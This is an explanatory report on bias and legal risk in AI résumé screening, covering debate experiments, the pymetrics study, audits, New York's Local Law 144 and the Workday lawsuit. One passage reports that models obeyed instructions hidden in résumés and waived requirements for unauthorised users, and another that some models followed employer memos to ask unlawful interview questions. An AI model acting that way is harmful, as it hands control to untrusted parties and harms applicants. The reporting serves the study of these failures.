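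The cut-off makes every model in the comparison look fairer than a stricter one would. Match Score selected 62 percent of Native American men and 70 percent of Hispanic women, far more than most employers would interview. If scores were normally distributed, the same underlying difference would give an impact ratio of about 0.70 at a cut-off that selected 10 percent of Hispanic women. This estimate is rough, partly because some groups are small, but it suggests that employers shouldn't assume the reported ratios will hold under their own cut-offs.

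Only a vendor with a large collection of hiring records can build such a model, so an employer would have to buy one. The paper gives little detail about the safeguards in Match Score, so a buyer could not tell which part of the design made the selection rates more even.

### Deliberation among several models

Employers might also hope that models discussing a case would correct one another. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested this in 600 simulated debates about hospital triage. In each debate, two language-model agents had three rounds to argue over how to divide scarce resources among eight patients. One agent followed an ethical framework, such as helping the worst-off patient. The other was either neutral or instructed to put some demographic groups ahead of others regardless of medical need.

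Chaki and colleagues argue that debate can produce fairer allocations than either agent would reach alone, but their main results support a more modest conclusion. When the fair-minded agent followed the rule about the worst-off patient, its final allocation met 67 percent of that patient's needs after a debate with the neutral partner and 59 percent after one with the biased partner. The biased partner's final allocation met only 6 percent. With other ethical frameworks, the biased partner's figure ranged from 19 to 50 percent, so the fair-minded agent's argument may have mattered. In every case, the fair-minded agent did somewhat worse with the biased partner than with the neutral one.

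Bias can also spread when no agent has been told to be biased. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had groups of models make a choice, look at one another's answers and choose again over several rounds. To explain the results, Okawa adapted a model from physics. Let $m$ be the group's average position, from −1 if everyone picks one option to 1 if everyone picks the other. The position in the next round is

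$$m_{t+1}=\tanh\left(\frac{J\,m_t+h}{T}\right)$$

where $J$ is the pull to conform, $h$ is each agent's initial bias and $T$ is the amount of randomness in its choices. Suppose the group starts evenly split, with $J=1$ and a slight bias of $h=0.05$. If $T=2$, it settles at about 0.05, which means that 52.5 percent favour the biased option. If $T=0.5$, its position moves to 0.10, 0.29, 0.59, 0.86 and 0.95 in successive rounds, and 97 percent end up favouring that option.

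The experiments showed the same pattern. In one task, models assigned jobs to Jane or John. At low temperature, copies of Llama 3.1 405B with a moderate initial bias converged on nearly unanimous stereotyped assignments within a few rounds. In another task, a group of GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommending investments quickly settled on American stocks. None of the tasks involved job applicants or loans. Okawa's estimates suggest that the tendency to conform was weak in the GPT models and strong in DeepSeek's.

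Combining GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek in one group weakened the biased consensus, as did mixing agents with different temperatures. Raising the temperature also helped, but in screening it would make each applicant's result depend more on chance.

An employer can set up a debate through ordinary interfaces if they let it choose the models and, ideally, the temperature. It can also collect several opinions without letting the models see one another's answers. In Okawa's equation, this sets $J$ to 0, and the group that reached 97 percent would stay at 55 percent. Independent votes don't remove a bias that all the models share, but they avoid the amplification caused by conformity.

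## Evidence from deployed hiring systems and the audits required of them

As of early December 2026, no large independent study appears to have measured the decisions of a language model that employers use to screen real applicants. The best evidence from real hiring concerns an older kind of algorithm, and most tests of language models are still laboratory experiments.

### Four million applications to 156 employers

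*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The pymetrics algorithms scored applicants on how they played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. The algorithms were not language models and did not read résumés. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation in the study. On average, 58 percent of a position's applicants passed, and employers typically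 rejected the rest.

With all positions pooled, the classifiers recommended 58.3 percent of applications from white applicants, 56.8 percent from Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent from Asian applicants and 52.5 percent from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold.

The disparities look worse when positions are examined separately. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions, which received 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 percent of positions and 14.74 percent of applications. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended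 at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 41,000 more applications would have advanced.

### How pooling hides a disparity

A vendor's pooled figures can be equal across groups even if its screening disadvantages the same group for every position. This could happen, for example, if a vendor screened 200 Black and 200 white applicants for two positions.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
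|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 90 of 150 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 10 of 50 (20%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both, pooled | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |

Both positions fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled ratio shows no disparity because most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the pass rate was higher for everyone. Opposite disparities can also cancel out when positions are pooled. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

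US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, so figures for separate positions are more appropriate than pooled ones. Even pooling positions by occupation can mislead. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, the disparities against Black and Asian applicants were visible only in architecture and engineering.

### What the pymetrics data imply for language models

The study shows that recommendation rates differed between groups but not why. The applications were not matched, and the researchers had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job. The PYMNTS article *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described the roughly 40,000 lost applications as coming from "qualified" candidates, which goes beyond the evidence. About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, so the number of affected applications could be considerably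 higher.

A matched-application audit of these classifiers would have found no difference when applicants' names were changed, because the classifiers scored only gameplay. Gameplay may still reflect an applicant's circumstances. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants pop balloons. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), one of the study's authors said that risk may look very different to someone living in poverty. The study did not test this explanation.

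Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each classifier before clients used it. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven of the classifiers and found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Because this correction targeted recommendations rather than text, the disparities support the stronger claim that a system can pass a fairness test on its decisions and still fail in other conditions. One plausible reason is that real applicants differed from the people in the company's test data.

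The pooling problem is arithmetic, so it also applies to language models. These models read names, colleges and career histories and learn from different data, so the percentages do not apply to them.

Reliance on one vendor may also carry over to language models. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10 percent failed every screening. If each application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, only about 3 percent would have failed all four. This comparison is rough because some positions were more selective than others, but the researchers accounted for this and still found more repeated rejection than expected by chance. In data from Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment with 108 large US firms, which did not share one screening vendor, repeated rejection was no more common than expected by chance.

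Employers whose screening tools use the same language model could reject the same people, though different prompts and cut-offs would reduce the overlap. Nobody has yet measured this with real applicants.

### A test of readiness for deployment

In November 2026, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb) audited four recent open models for résumé screening: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The audit focused on deployment, but it used 210 synthetic résumés for 14 Indian job descriptions and did not test a deployed system. The researchers removed required qualifications from some résumés and added preferred ones to others, then compared several ways of asking the models for a judgment.

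Yes/no decisions often stayed the same despite these changes. For a software engineering job, MiniMax gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0, a version without three required qualifications 59.5, and a version with three more preferred qualifications 81.2, but it shortlisted all three every time. As with the small models that accepted almost everyone, the absence of a gap between groups in these decisions would be weak evidence of fairness.

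Scores were more sensitive but were not comparable across models. The cut-off that best reproduced a model's own yes/no decisions was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two. A score of 65 would therefore pass with MiniMax and Nemotron but fail with the others. An employer that switched models but kept its old cut-off could change its selection rate, and with it the impact ratio, without noticing.

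All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first. Earlier studies by Rozado and by Chen and Xiao found the opposite, a tendency to favour the first candidate, so an employer can't correct for order without testing its own model.

Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes, but individual scores sometimes differed sharply. GPT-OSS gave the same résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such examples after seeing the scores, and some ran in the opposite direction, so the differences may be random variation.

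The audit also tested whether people without authority could change a decision. Models often waived a requirement when a user without permission asked them to, and most followed instructions hidden in a résumé. Clear rules about permissions and a marked boundary around untrusted text reduced both problems, though not equally in every model. A fairness instruction has the same weakness if any recruiter can add a line that contradicts it.

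### Compliance with employment law under pressure

*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested whether models follow employment law when an employer's own documents push against it. Each of 18 models was given a bank of 200 interview questions, 50 of them unlawful under US federal rules, and told to select 25. Unlawful questions included "Are you pregnant?" and "What religious holidays do you observe?" Choosing at random would make 25 percent of the selections unlawful.

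When given only a job title or description, no model asked more than 6.6 percent unlawful questions. Some models asked far more when also given a memo, such as a company policy that required assessment of personal matters or an insurer's demand for candidates without pre-existing conditions. With the policy memo, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from zero to 63.4 percent, or about 16 of its 25 questions. With the insurance memo, GPT-4o-mini reached 41.7 percent, while the newer GPT-5.4 reached only 0.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero throughout.

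An instruction naming the relevant laws lowered the median model's rate by 10.6 percentage points under the policy memo, and cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average across all the memos from 36.9 to 1.2 percent. Adding the full legal text, about 1,700 tokens, made little further difference. Apparently the models already had the legal information, and the instruction led them to put it ahead of the memo.

A model's behavior without a memo did not reliably predict its behavior with one, although 18 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The hiring gaps that appeared when researchers added realistic company details raise the same concern. But HireWatch tests whether models follow an employer's wishes or the law when a memo openly asks for prohibited information, which is different from measuring hidden bias. The test also switched off extended reasoning where possible, counted refusals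 as full compliance, and did not ask the models to accept or reject anyone.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of employment discrimination, and different tests detect them. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes them as intentional discrimination, known as disparate treatment, and unintended but unjustified or avoidable discrimination, known as disparate impact. Rejecting an applicant because of race is disparate treatment. A rule that never mentions race but screens out Black applicants at a much higher rate may have a disparate impact, and an employer can defend the rule by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

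A matched-application audit comes closer to testing for disparate treatment because it shows whether a name alone changes the decision. It does not establish intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count when a model responds to a name that nobody told it to consider. Impact ratios measure group outcomes and can reveal possible disparate impact. The two measures can give different results. A name could not change the pymetrics classifiers' decisions, yet many positions had low impact ratios. An instruction to ignore race addresses only disparate treatment.

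Federal enforcement of the disparate-impact rule has weakened. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, an April 2025 executive order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using the rule, and the EEOC's guidance on adverse impact from AI has been deleted. The order did not repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue.

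### What New York City's Local Law 144 measures

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

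If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a disparity at the employer's actual cut-off. In the earlier example with group averages of 60 and 58, the median would be 59 if the groups were the same size. About 54 percent of group A and 46 percent of group B would score above it, for an impact ratio of 0.85. At the stricter cut-off of 72.8, the ratio was 0.69.

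The city's guidance also allows a vendor to supply data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues say the official example appears to merge all the data, which would hide disparities as the pymetrics figures did. Suppose one of ten equally large employers selects 30 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, as Mistral did with Meta's details in the prompt, while the other nine select 40 percent of each. The pooled impact ratio would be 0.97.

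An audit of a single employer's real decisions would probably catch a gap that large. It would miss several other failures from the laboratory studies:

- decisions that flip with the name but cancel out on average
- lower salary estimates for women
- a penalty for disabled applicants, since disability is not among the audited categories
- a gap that appears after the employer changes its prompt or model, until the next audit

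An audit based on impact ratios would also miss differences confined to a model's activations, which some researchers want auditors to test. Submitting matched applications through the employer's full system would reveal decisions that flip when only an applicant's demographic details change and, if the auditor varied the right details, most other bias in the decisions. Auditors would still need impact ratios, which can reveal proxies they did not think to vary.

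All of this assumes that employers comply. Employers have discretion over whether the law covers their tools, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that this discretion has limited the law's effect. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day and cites a December 2025 state audit that criticized the city's enforcement.

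### The case against Workday

The most prominent lawsuit over automated hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Judge Rita Lin's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* summarises Derek Mobley's complaint, which alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday sells the software and is not the employer, so the suit's theory is that it is liable as the employers' agent, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* reports that Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

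In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective action over alleged age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's argument that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer chooses and configures its own features. According to Mills, the hearing date is March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

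The case concerns features that match applicants' skills to a job, measure how well an application fits, and suggest past applicants to recruiters. These features may not use language models, and the rulings do not depend on what kind of algorithm they use.

In May 2026, a California federal court refused to make Workday give plaintiffs its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could tell customers that it tests for bias without losing that privilege. The court also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. A vendor may therefore know that its tool has a low impact ratio while applicants and outside researchers have no way to check.

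### California's rules

California applies its existing discrimination law to automated hiring. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They also make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. They do not require a published audit like New York's. PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that legislators were advancing bills that would add testing and transparency duties for employers and developers.

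In June 2026, the court in the Workday case let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the ruling may expose vendors to the law even when applicants live and apply for jobs in other states. The court relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own conduct. This potential liability gives vendors a reason to test their tools, regardless of what federal agencies do.

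### What human review adds

The evidence is thin and mixed on whether it helps to have a person make the final decision, a safeguard employers often cite in response to concerns about bias. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which biased recommendations from language models changed the decisions of people reviewing résumés. Bommasani and colleagues cite one study in which people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people deciding alone, and others in which following such recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates. Overruling the algorithm does not always improve hiring either, since Roy and colleagues also cite research that linked managers' exceptions to test-based recommendations with shorter employee tenure.

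People yield to the same pressures as models. When Nghiem and colleagues gave their task to human resources professionals, the professionals chose unlawful questions 1.2 percent of the time without a memo and 11.6 percent of the time with the policy memo. Half of the models exceeded that second rate. An instruction naming the relevant laws lowered the professionals' rate to 1.9 percent, so reminders helped people as well as models.

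The number of applications limits review even more. Pymetrics positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications each. At a typical rejection rate, about 1,000 of those applicants would be rejected, and spending a minute on each rejected application would take about 17 hours. Recruiters therefore tend to review only applicants the algorithm recommended, which cannot help anyone it wrongly rejected.

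A recruiter could review a random sample of 100 rejections in under two hours. The check would be more independent if the recruiter judged each application with the name removed and before seeing the model's answer or explanation. Karvonen and Marks found that the explanation may give no sign that the name affected the decision.
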